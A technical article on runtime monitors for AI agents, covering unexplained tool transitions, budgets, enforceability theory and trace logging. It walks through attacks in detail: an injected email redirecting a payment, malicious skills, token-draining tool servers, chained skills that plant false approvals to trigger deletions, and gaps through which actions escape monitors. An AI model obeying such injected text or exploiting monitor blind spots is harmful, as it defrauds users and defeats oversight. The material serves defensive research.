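# Runtime Monitors for AI Agents: Flagging Unexplained Tool Transitions and Enforcing Budgets

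## Agents, tools, trajectories and runtime monitors

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one to read a file, search the web or send money. Agents now handle email, bookkeeping, travel booking and programming, and a single task can take dozens of calls with no person watching each one. A runtime monitor is a component outside the model that reads the record of those calls during the run and can flag a step, pause the run or block a call.

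Such a monitor can flag a move from one tool to the next that nothing in the task explains. It can also enforce a budget, which is a limit on the run's calls, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that providers count to measure a model's use).

### A payment in three calls

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking assistant from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. Both runs make the same three calls in the same order: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions`, `send_money`. Suppose the user has asked the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. In the honest run, the first call returns the invoice, the second returns the account's history, where the supplier's account number already appears, and the third sends money to that number. In the attacked run, the inbox contains an email with an instruction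 to pay "the March difference". The history is the same, but the transfer goes to an account number that appears only in the text of the email.

A run's trajectory, which many papers call a trace, is the ordered record of the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results. A cross-tool transition is the step from one tool to the next, so this run has two. The honest run and the attacked run have identical transitions if we compare only tool names. They differ in the provenance of one argument, meaning where the payee's account number came from.

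Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. The host is the application that starts the connections, a client is a connector inside that application, and a server is a program that offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. In the July 2026 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client may query a server's capabilities before making any other request. The mailbox and the bank in the example could each have their own server, so someone other than the agent's operator may have written the tool descriptions that the model reads.

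A skill is a larger, reusable unit of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, formally define a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that picks actions or calls further skills, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which other software can call it. They compare a tool to an operating system call and a skill to a library routine. In the Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference documents. The format comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* dates its release as an open standard to 18 December 2025. A skill for paying invoices might list the three calls above as a procedure. Moves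 between skills also count as cross-tool transitions.

### How a run goes off course

A language model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An email that the agent opens to find an invoice can therefore act as a command. This is called prompt injection, and it happens in the attacked payment run. Third-party skills increase the risk because they consist of instructions that the model is meant to follow. Jiang and colleagues study ClawHavoc, a campaign that got nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major agent marketplace and stole users' access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials.

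An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, ran agents through simulated procurement projects where the agent had to carry out each step once, unless the user ordered a repeat. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate. A few turns later, the user mentioned the certificate again with a new work-order number but did not order any work redone, and the agent booked the work a second time. It made the same mistake when given an accurate checklist that marked the step as done. The larger of the two open models tested, without reasoning at each turn, got 38% of episodes entirely right from the conversation alone and 55% with the checklist. Reasoning at each turn narrowed the gap between the set-ups.

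Repeating a finished step once is a small error, but an agent can get stuck in a loop of such repetitions. If it fails to register its own progress, or keeps retrying a call that returns the same error, it may continue until something outside it intervenes, using more tokens each round. The final answer may not reveal this behavior. *AgentLTL (2026)* shows two runs of a code question-answering agent that reached identical answers through different sequences of calls.

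### Where the monitor sits

In each cycle of a run, the model proposes a call, and the harness (the ordinary software around the model) executes it and returns the result to the model. A monitor is most useful between the proposal and the execution. At this point, Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, distinguishes decision events, which hold the operation back until the monitors reach a verdict, from observation events, which only report that something is happening. A monitor that receives only observations can raise an alarm but cannot stop the call that triggered it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents (2026)* also places its check between proposal and execution, after the agent has reasoned about its next action and before that action runs.

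Holding a tool call until a monitor responds adds little delay in itself. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded call took about 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor attached and 0.57 milliseconds with one that responded immediately. These figures exclude the time a monitor takes to evaluate the call, which could be far longer if it uses a second language model.

When the monitor pauses `send_money`, it can have access to the user's request, the two earlier calls and their results, and the amount and payee of the pending transfer. It does not have access to the pending call's result or the agent's later actions. The available information is enough to tell the two payment runs apart, and is more than several related defences have.

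An output filter reads the text the model produces, but the attacked run can end with an ordinary payment confirmation. A skill scanner inspects a package before installation. It might have caught some of the ClawHavoc skills, but this attack involves no skill and arrives by email after the scan is over. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, but one that lets the agent reach the bank for the legitimate transfer also lets it reach the bank for the fraudulent one. Someone reviewing the logs afterwards could apply the monitor's rule to the same record and get the right verdict, but the money would already have left the account.

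Not everyone keeps to these distinctions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them (2026)* uses the term "runtime monitoring" for a set-up in which the agent reviews its own recent trace at checkpoints, against a list of known failure types. This review does happen during the run, but the reviewer is the same model that the planted email may already have steered, which is a good reason to keep the monitor outside that model.

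A monitor can check only what passes through the point where it is placed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) count 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which of them each of eight monitor placements covers. A gateway in front of the tool servers receives tool requests with their full arguments, but it misses programs that the harness starts locally and network connections that the agent's own code opens. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can observe nearly everything the agent's processes do, but its records omit message contents, such as the payee's account number. Five paths escape every placement outside the kernel, including background processes that outlive the call that started them. Most of this coverage map comes from analysis, because the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths. In practice, a monitor on `send_money` does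 not guard payments if the agent can write a script that contacts the bank directly.

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents unsafe effects under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a point that can hold it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor checks the real history.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe candidate.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, really does keep the call from going out.

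The second condition is easy to overlook. Two payments that arrive together may each fit under a spending limit that their sum exceeds.

### What counts as unexplained

As a working definition, a transition is unexplained if no user request, declared workflow, trusted earlier data or approval accounts for it. A transition includes the tools' arguments as well as their names. In the honest run, the user's request accounts for the move to `send_money` and the transaction history accounts for the payee. In the attacked run, nothing on the list accounts for the payee, because the email is earlier data but isn't trusted. An approval must also come from a trusted source. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

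The field has no agreed definition, and its terms differ in meaning. The programming-agent monitor above looks for "behavioral drift". *AgentGuard (2026)* learns its rules from "anomalous" trajectories, meaning failures that someone has already reviewed. *AgentLTL* measures "procedural compliance". *Beyond Component Testing (2026)*, a review of how to validate agent systems, uses the term "trajectory-level drift" and lists as an open question which monitors could detect it early enough to contain the damage.

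Drift and anomaly are departures from a pattern, which can have a good explanation. A first payment to a new supplier is unusual, but it is explained if the user named the supplier and the account number. In the attacked run, the sequence of calls is entirely normal but the payee is unexplained. Unexplained steps are not necessarily harmful, since an agent may find a sensible shortcut that nobody declared. A user may also explicitly ask for something destructive, which makes the step explained but still harmful. The definition identifies steps that still need a reason, and whether a given reason is good enough remains a judgement.

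### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some requirements lie beyond any monitor, however good its data. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Write a run as a sequence of steps σ, and let P(σ) be true when the run is acceptable. A monitor of this kind can enforce P only if three things hold:

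1. P judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs that might have happened.
2. If P fails on a finite run τ, it fails on every continuation of τ.
3. If P fails on a run σ, it already fails on some finite beginning of σ.

The second condition follows because the monitor has no information about later steps. The run might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens.

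"Never pay an unknown payee" is a safety property. Let K be the set of payees that trusted sources have supplied so far. The rule fails at the first call that pays someone outside K, which is the third call in the attacked run. Nothing later can repair the violation, even a lookup that returns the payee, because the payee was unknown when the payment was made. The monitor only needs to store K and check each payee against it. "At most 50 calls" is a safety property for the same reason. It fails at the 51st call, no later call can lower the count, and the monitor only needs a counter.

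Schneider describes such monitors as automata that move between states as steps come in. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state where no file has been read and sending is allowed. A file read moves it to a second state, which has no transition for a send, so an attempted send ends the run. Schneider notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. Toyoda and colleagues' 15 paths present the same difficulty in an agent.

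"The task eventually finishes", by contrast, is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can still be continued into an acceptable one. After 400 useless calls, the 401st might complete the work. A monitor can therefore never declare the rule broken after a finite run, so the third condition fails. In Schneider's example of a sale, a monitor can bar a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show the same asymmetry. A gate that refused to book finished, cancelled or blocked steps raised the share of fully correct episodes to 98% in the setting where the checklist reached 55%. The errors that such a gate does not prevent include steps that the agent should have carried out but did not.

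Time limits need careful wording for a related reason. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a bound on waiting when the bound counts execution steps but not when it counts seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. A monitor that controls an agent's tool calls can enforce "no tool call after the first 60 seconds", but it cannot enforce "the user has an answer within 60 seconds".

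When a rule is unenforceable, an operator can enforce a stricter one instead. A cap of 50 calls guarantees that the calls end, but it also stops every legitimate task that needs more than 50, and it does not ensure that the task gets done. Schneider gives the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all and therefore satisfies every safety property.

A monitor can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors, called edit automata, that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Everything an edit automaton outputs must obey the rule (soundness), and a run that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning (transparency). Transparency protects only runs that comply with the rule as written, so a transparent monitor can still block an honest first payment to a new supplier if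 the rule forbids it.

An edit automaton can enforce more than a monitor that can only halt, because it can hold back a series of actions while making them appear to the program to have gone through. It releases the actions once the series turns out to be acceptable, much as a database holds back a transaction's changes until it commits. For example, a rule might require any run that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt cannot enforce this rule, because every run violates it until the audit happens. An edit automaton can hold back all actions until the audit and then release them. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for a class they call renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties.

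The automaton cannot enforce termination. Every finite run satisfies that policy, so the automaton has to allow each action in case it is the last, and it would never stop an endless run. Schneider shows that letting a monitor notify the program as well as halt it does not change the set of enforceable policies. Telling an agent that a call was refused and letting it try something else therefore adds nothing in principle, though it may be much less disruptive than halting an agent halfway through a long task.

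A monitor can pretend to perform an action only while the program does not need a real response, and this limit matters a good deal for agents. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor cannot pretend to send it, wait for the reply, see what the program does with the reply and then decide not to send the email, because the reply depends on a person receiving the message. A payment can wait in a queue until someone approves it, if the agent can continue without the bank's response. Many tool calls are more like the email, because the agent makes them to get a result it will use in the next step.

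## Harm that leaves the final answer correct

Most agent benchmarks score a run by its outcome, such as whether the right flight ended up in the database. Operators can do the same in production, which takes much less work than watching every call. But a run can pass an outcome check after using hundreds of times the normal number of tokens, or after deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

Outcome checks miss many violations even without an attacker. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a judge model to re-examine three models' runs on τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. The judge was given the policy and the full transcripts. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes had broken some requirement. Some violations were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule,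 which a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss. The percentages depend on the judge model's judgement, and a manual review of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark.

Breaking a rule is not always harmful, either. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines runs on a later version of the benchmark. In 128 of 140 traces from a Claude model, the agent broke the protocol by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which does not appear to harm anyone.

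Attackers have a reason to keep the answer correct, since a failed task draws attention.

### A correct answer at 658 times the tokens

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how a malicious tool server can increase an agent's bill. The attacker controls only the server, which the agent calls because the task requires it. The server's replies make the agent call the same tool repeatedly with very long arguments until the server returns the normal result. The trace contains a chain of calls to one tool, with nearly all the output tokens in the arguments, followed by an ordinary answer.

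The experiments used 464 requests from two public tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL, and six open-weight models in a simulated agent. Each request normally needs one tool. The largest increase was for Mistral Large on BFCL, where average output per request rose from 87 tokens without the attack to 57,255 with it, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase for any model on either benchmark was about 66-fold.

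Mistral Large normally solved 83.8% of the BFCL requests. Under attack, it both produced the long chain and solved the task in 78.2% of runs. The gap between these two measures was 1.9 points for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench and 19 points for a DeepSeek-trained version of Llama on BFCL. The measure under attack excludes runs that solved the task without the long chain, so the attack may have reduced task success by less than these gaps.

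The attack also slowed work for other users of the same hardware. When Zhou and colleagues ran a normal workload alongside the attacked agent, the workload's throughput fell by about half.

The factor of 658 is not a forecast, because the simulator returned placeholder data, the tasks were short, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, well behind those that agents use in late 2026. The baseline was also only 87 tokens. A long programming task can use 57,255 tokens for good reasons, so that total is suspicious only compared with what this request should have needed.

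### Why the safety judges stayed silent

Zhou and colleagues also tried several detectors on the attacked runs. One prompted the model to consider whether to abort its own behavior. Two others, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, are models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and they took the whole interaction trace as input. Each of these three detectors flagged under 3% of the attacked runs.

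The detectors often flagged runs under an older attack that pads the model's reasoning with unrelated puzzles. The tool-server attack is harder to detect because each call looks like a required step of a legitimate procedure, and no single message contains anything dangerous. The guard models received evidence of the overspending as input, but they were trained to look for unsafe content.

A perplexity filter did no better. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and some defences use it to catch strange inputs. Zhou and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest perplexity of any benign tool description. With Llama as the detector, the attack scored 13.3, well below the threshold of 59.3.

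Newer guard models may be better at recognizing unsafe actions. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that guards built to check content generally perform poorly on agent-safety benchmarks, particularly when the verdict depends on tool use over several steps. Its own guard, trained to judge individual steps, reaches about 84% accuracy on such benchmarks. We can't infer from that result how it would handle a run whose only fault is its length.

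By contrast, a simple token counter can detect the difference between 57,255 tokens and 87, provided it counts the right tokens. A fixed cap on that count limits the loss but doesn't stop the attack.

### Cost that builds up in the input

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack in a real deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The agent had its normal system prompt, skills and shell access, and was tested with three paid commercial models. A malicious third-party skill created extra work by requiring several rounds of "verification" before it returned the requested data. Across the models and the attack's three intensity settings, the median cumulative input was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of a normal request.

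| Model | Input tokens, normal and heaviest setting | Output tokens, normal and heaviest setting | Expected result at heaviest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 and 218,697 | 267 and 1,273 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 and 154,844 | 719 and 3,667 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 and 310,394 | 343 and 5,333 | No |

On Gemini, the attacked run produced only 1,273 output tokens, about as many as a two-page answer, so an output limit loose enough for ordinary work would not have triggered. The simulated agents in *Beyond Max Tokens* had to generate the long arguments themselves, but an agent with a shell can write a short script to generate them. Gemini switched to a script partway through, and DeepSeek did so early on. The scripts kept their output low, but both agents still had to complete the extra rounds, and each round sent the accumulated conversation back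 to the model.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this kind of growth. A model needs the earlier conversation in order to continue, so the provider processes and charges for that history again at each call. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more. Leaving out the model's own messages, N model calls then read a total of

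N × P + (N(N − 1) / 2) × T

input tokens. With P = 3,000 and T = 2,000, ten calls read 120,000 tokens and twenty calls read 440,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input. A single oversized result early in the run adds to the bill at every later call.

Amplification factors depend heavily on what the attacked run is compared with. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report a session whose cumulative input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. The harmless ten-call run above scores 40 on that measure. *Clawdrain* reports a factor of 16.40 for Gemini, which compares attacked runs with the median of normal requests. When Dong and Lu compared one attacked Gemini run with its matched normal run, the factor was 8.89. The attacked run also made nine more model calls and six more tool calls, and took 56 seconds longer.

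The attack's effect on cost is less certain than its effect on token use. At list prices, Gemini's cost per request rose from about $0.02 to $0.29. But about 91% of the attacked run's input was cached, meaning the provider had already processed the same text and might charge less for it. Dong and Lu therefore treat their cost figures as upper bounds.

The user may not notice any of this as it happens. A chat window may list the repeated calls, while a terminal may replace them with short progress messages. A scheduled run may show nothing, so the calls go unnoticed until someone reads the logs and usage records.

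Amplification does not always preserve the answer. In *Clawdrain*, the run that used the most tokens, on Claude, failed to return the expected result. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, found a similar split between token use and task success with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash, on customer-service tasks. Without their defence, runs averaged 179,400 tokens under normal conditions and 912,800 when one tool result contained 512 KiB of repetitive text. Injecting up to four timeout errors per task raised token use by only about a fifth, to 218,300, but reduced task success from 76% to 43%. Someone monitoring only token use could easily miss this drop in success, and monitoring only outcomes would not measure the extra tokens caused by the repetitive text.

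### Unwanted actions alongside finished work

Some harm barely changes the token count. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave agents 91 sandboxed tasks that combined ordinary requests with a malicious skill. For each task, they specified in advance what counted as a successful attack, such as a changed configuration file or data sent to a stand-in address. With a minimal set of tools, Kimi K2.6 carried out the harmful step in 75 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17. Models often completed the requested task and treated the harmful step as a normal part of the workflow.

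The surrounding software changed these results. When Sonnet ran inside Claude Code, a full agent framework, instead of the minimal set-up, successful attacks rose from 17 to 33, and the number of tasks where it explicitly blocked or refused the attack rose from 30 to 56. Many runs in the minimal set-up had never reached the harmful part of the skill. A low count of successful attacks can therefore mean that the agent didn't get far enough to be at risk.

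Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured together whether the agent took the unwanted action and whether it completed the user's task in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*. In their attacks, an agent uses several malicious skills in sequence. While following an early skill, it writes a file that records real progress but also contains a false claim that a further action is approved. While following a later skill, it reads the file and takes that action. For example, a user asks for a summary and tells the agent to preserve the source files. The agent delivers the summary and then deletes one of the sources because its notes mark that file as ready for cleanup.

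In the trace of such a run, the agent writes to a status file, reads that file under another skill, and then performs a deletion that the user's request does not account for. The move to the deletion is an unexplained transition, as defined earlier. The only approval for the deletion comes from the status file, which the agent wrote under a malicious skill's instructions.

The experiments covered six models and four kinds of unwanted action:

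- sending task material outside the requested deliverable
- downloading and running an outside script
- deleting an existing file
- writing content that conflicts with the source

The agents carried out the selected action in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the action rather than just preparing for it. For a deletion, the specific file chosen in advance had to be gone. Every model was vulnerable to every kind of action, with success rates between 54.8% and 90.3%.

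On GPT-5.4, the attack success rate across all four actions was 84.3%. It dropped to 17.4% when one skill contained all the instructions, and to 3.5% when one skill stated the unwanted goal. The single-skill version also removed the shared file, so the comparison can't show whether the separate skills or the file made the difference. Either way, the result is a good reason to monitor moves between skills. Relying on the agent's own caution was not enough, since most attacks on GPT-5.4 still succeeded when a prompt told it to check such files against the user's request.

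Dong and colleagues scored the user's task by the share of automatic checks that passed. On GPT-5.4, the four attacks changed this score by only 2.6 percentage points on average. Scores on other models varied more. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score fell from 70.1% to 41.0% under the attack that sent material outside, but rose from 42.1% to 62.1% under the attack that ran an outside script. The task score is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack took place.

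Outcome checks can also miss errors in the final output, as the attacks that wrote conflicting content show. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacker's content in 90.3% of attempts. The final output was wrong in these runs, but the model's task score fell only from 90.4% to 89.6%.

These scores are averages over all runs in a condition, including those where the attack failed, so we cannot tell from them how many runs combined a successful attack with a fully correct task.

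A fifth attack made the agents repeat work. After finishing a unit of the task, they returned to the first stage and began another unit. Dong and colleagues tested this attack on 15 tasks per model, and averaged across tasks the ratio of tokens used under attack to tokens used normally. With so few tasks, one extreme case can greatly raise the average.

| Model | Tokens relative to normal | Task score, normal | Task score, attacked |
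|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.39 times | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.33 times | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.66 times | 57.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.00 times | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.42 times | 46.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.20 times | 69.9% | 56.6% |

Only Kimi's score did not drop, and its token use increased the most. Gemini used slightly more than twice its normal tokens, and its score still fell by 13 points.

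### Signals in the trajectory

All these runs left traces that a monitor could use, but repetition, the most obvious signal, must be defined carefully. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result. An agent that checks a changing value, such as the status of a delivery, is therefore not counted as repeating itself. But this definition would miss the chains in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because each successful call in them included a new step number.

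*CARE-PO* (2026) uses a looser test based on token overlap, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two calls to the same tool are near-duplicates if the overlap is at least 0.8 for their arguments and at least 0.9 for their results. This test would probably catch a chain where only a step number changes.

Neither test suits the repeated-work attack, in which the agent may produce something new on each pass. Chen and colleagues' defence checks for identical calls, repeated errors and a lack of verified progress, but it might count a loop that keeps changing the task's files as progress. To catch the attack, a monitor needs information about which stages are complete and whether the task calls for another pass.

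Ordinary agents also produce many of these signals. In *CARE-PO*, a judge model labelled 61.0% of a small model's calls on a general-assistant benchmark as removable. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts repetition from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. Across three sets of tasks, 24 of the 159 runs with such repetition still succeeded.

The table lists what a monitor can still look for when the final answer looks right. The innocent causes are partly illustrative.

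| Signal | What the trajectory shows | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra calls | More model or tool calls than comparable runs | Nine more model calls and six more tool calls on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dong and Lu) | Inefficient planning |
| Repeats | The same or nearly the same call, with little new in the result | Long chains of calls to one tool (Zhou and colleagues) | A retry after a temporary failure |
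| Re-read context | Cumulative input grows much faster than output | 218,697 input tokens and 1,273 output tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dong and Lu) | A long document that the task needs |
| Latency | The run takes longer than comparable runs | 56 more seconds on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dong and Lu) | A slow tool or a busy provider |
| Unrequested side effect | A deletion, transfer, script or write that the request does not account for | 512 of 690 attempts across six models (Dong and colleagues) | A necessary step that the user did not spell out |
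| Return to a finished stage | Work starts again after the stage's output is complete | 36.39 times the normal tokens on Kimi K2.6 (Dong and colleagues) | A correction, or a task with several units |

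## Recording a trace that a monitor can judge

A monitor can distinguish the legitimate payment run from the attacked one only if the trace shows where the payee's account number came from. Many tool-call logs omit this, along with who approved a call and which skill the agent was following. Without this information, a monitor can still flag every payment, but it can't tell which ones are explained.

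### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event in a trace. The questions in the table follow the ordinary meaning of the field names.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When did the event happen? |
| `actor` | Who acted: the user, the agent or a sub-agent? |
| `tool` | Which function did the agent call? |
| `action` | What kind of action is it, such as a read, a payment or a deletion? |
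| `object` | Which file, invoice or device does it affect? |
| `recipient` | Who gets the money, message or data? |
| `source` | Where did the values in the call come from? |
| `approval_id` | Which approval, if any, covers the action? |
| `session_id` | Which session does the event belong to? |
| `state_before` | What was the state of the affected system before the call? |
| `state_after` | What was it afterwards? |
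| `trust_domain` | Does the source belong to the user, a trusted system or an outsider? |

Here are three invented `send_money` events, as they might look when the monitor has to decide:

| Field | Known supplier | Planted account | New supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 12 Nov 2026, 09:14:07 | 12 Nov 2026, 10:02:31 | 12 Nov 2026, 11:40:52 |
| `actor` | payments agent | payments agent | payments agent |
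| `tool` | `send_money` | `send_money` | `send_money` |
| `action` | financial | financial | financial |
| `object` | invoice 1042 | "the March difference" | invoice 1043 |
| `recipient` | account ending 7731 | account ending 9064 | account ending 2258 |
| `source` | result of `get_transactions` | text of an email | text of an email |
| `approval_id` | none | none | a-17 |
| `session_id` | s-81 | s-82 | s-83 |
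| `state_before` | balance 5,200 | balance 4,720 | balance 4,720 |
| `state_after` | empty | empty | empty |
| `trust_domain` | bank records | outside email | outside email |

The payments to the planted account and to the new supplier both take the payee from an email. They differ only in the approval, so a-17 must trace back to a message in which the user agreed to pay that account. The `state_after` field is empty because the call has not run yet. The harness can fill it in later so the monitor can use it to judge the next call.

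Kekatos and colleagues argue that recording these fields adds little overhead, because the harness has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That is true of the time, the tool and the session. The source is harder to record, since the model's output does not identify which text a number was copied from. The harness has to search earlier results for the same value, which may appear in several places. One source per event may also be too few. In the payment to the known supplier, the account number comes from the bank's records but the amount probably comes from the emailed invoice. Storing a source for each argument would solve this.

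Claude Code's event counter can't always show the order of events, because it restarts with each new process and a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties.

### Sorting tools into action classes

Canonicalisation maps raw tool names to common action classes, so that one rule about payments can cover `send_money`, `wire_transfer` and any other name a bank's server uses. Kekatos and colleagues use five risky classes: destroying something, removing a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or setting. Their script puts a tool in a class if the tool's name contains a listed string, such as `delete` or `transfer`.

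The script recognises approvals in the same way. One recorded run consists of calls to `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Canonicalisation reduces it to an approval followed by a destructive action. A rule that requires approval before deletion therefore does not flag the run, even though the name `confirm_for_deletion` does not establish that a person confirmed anything.

Matching on parts of tool names can seriously misclassify calls. The approval list at first included `ack`, for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack", so 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals. Each one suppressed every later rule in its run. Matching on `transaction` also classified read-only lookups of past payments as financial actions. Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected both errors during validation. In the Slack tasks, fixing the approval errors raised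 detection of successful attacks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

They tested the corrected script on 54 tool names that they had labelled by hand. The script assigned 30 risky-class labels, of which 27 were right, for a precision of 0.90. It missed 5 of the 32 labels in the hand-made set, for a recall of 0.84. It got 47 of the 54 tools exactly right. These figures may slightly overstate the script's accuracy, because 20 of the 54 tools were read-only lookups, which it now excludes by their prefixes. Before the correction for lookups, its precision on this set was 0.84.

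Kekatos and colleagues then repeated their tests with other mappings. They measured detection as the share of attacks that triggered at least one of five rules, each of which requires an approval before one class of risky action.

| Mapping | Detection, AgentDojo | Benign runs flagged, AgentDojo | Detection, STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, as corrected | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Hand labels where available | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
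| Tools with more than one class left out | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

A fourth mapping, which added the hand labels to the keyword classes instead of replacing them, gave the same results as the hand labels alone. More accurate classes caught more attacks but also flagged 1.5 times as many benign runs. The mapping labelled more tools as risky, and the traces held no approvals that could clear the legitimate uses.

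An operator with a fixed set of tools can avoid most naming errors by assigning a class to each tool when installing it. That does not work for a shell, where one tool name covers everything from listing files to deleting them, so the class has to come from the command.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Because the approvals were missing, Kekatos and colleagues checked which fields existing benchmarks supply. They examined AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step, and R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. For comparison, they counted approvals in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A dash means they gave no figure.

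| Measure | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or records | 6,899 | 483 | 571 | 1,980 |
| Explicit approval event | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | – |
| Recipient identified | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% | – |
| Object identified | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none | – |
| User messages per run, average | 1.00 | 2.61 | – | 7.08 |
| Approval before the harmful step or change | 0% | 0.6% | – | 52.5% |

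AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge also lack structured records of state and do not mark which actions are reversible. These gaps limit what anyone can learn about monitors from replaying the runs, though they are not faults in themselves, since all three were built to measure attacks and agent behaviour.

A user can approve an action only if they get a turn after the agent proposes it. An AgentDojo run has one user message, at the start, so an `approval_id` column in its logs would be empty. STAC's users get further turns, and a loose search of their messages finds approval language in 70 chains. Only three of those approvals come before the harmful step, because the attacks work by reaching that step without going back to the user.

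In τ-bench, the written policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking or an order. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs for language granting permission before the change and found it in 1,039. About 89% of runs contain a change, so the search found no approval in roughly two in five of those. Either the agent skipped the confirmation or the customer phrased it in a way the search missed.

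None of τ-bench's 26 tools is for approvals. Users give approval in the conversation, so a recorder that stores only tool calls would miss every approval. The harness can avoid searching free text for approvals by showing the user a confirmation prompt and giving each answer its own identifier.

Claude Code logs the source of each permission decision, such as a user's one-time "yes", an automatic check or a configured rule. If a user in the interactive terminal chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code attributes that first decision to the user and later matching calls to configuration. According to Anthropic, the log entry does not include which rule or setting allowed a call. A monitor therefore cannot treat an entry attributed to configuration as a person's approval of one particular payment.

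In a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, recording extra fields reduced false alarms, but the monitor also caught fewer attacks. When the trace recorded only the action class, a rule against unapproved payments fired on 11 of 25 benign runs and 79.2% of successful attacks. When the rule could also check whether the payee appeared in earlier account data, it fired on 6 benign runs and 70.0% of successful attacks. Kekatos and colleagues could not test the effect of approvals or timestamps, because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained either.

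### Skills and sub-agents

The twelve fields do not record which skill was active at each call, although moves between skills are transitions too. A monitor needs at least one more field for the skill, and a link from each sub-agent to the agent that started it.

Claude Code logs an event when a skill starts and records whether the user typed its command, the model chose it or another skill invoked it. If the user typed the command, that partly explains why the skill ran. Each logged model request also includes the name of the active skill, which sub-agents inherit. By default, however, the log replaces the names of third-party plugin skills with the same placeholder, so it doesn't show a handover from one to another, like those in the chained-skill attacks of Dong and colleagues. Administrators can turn on logging of the real names.

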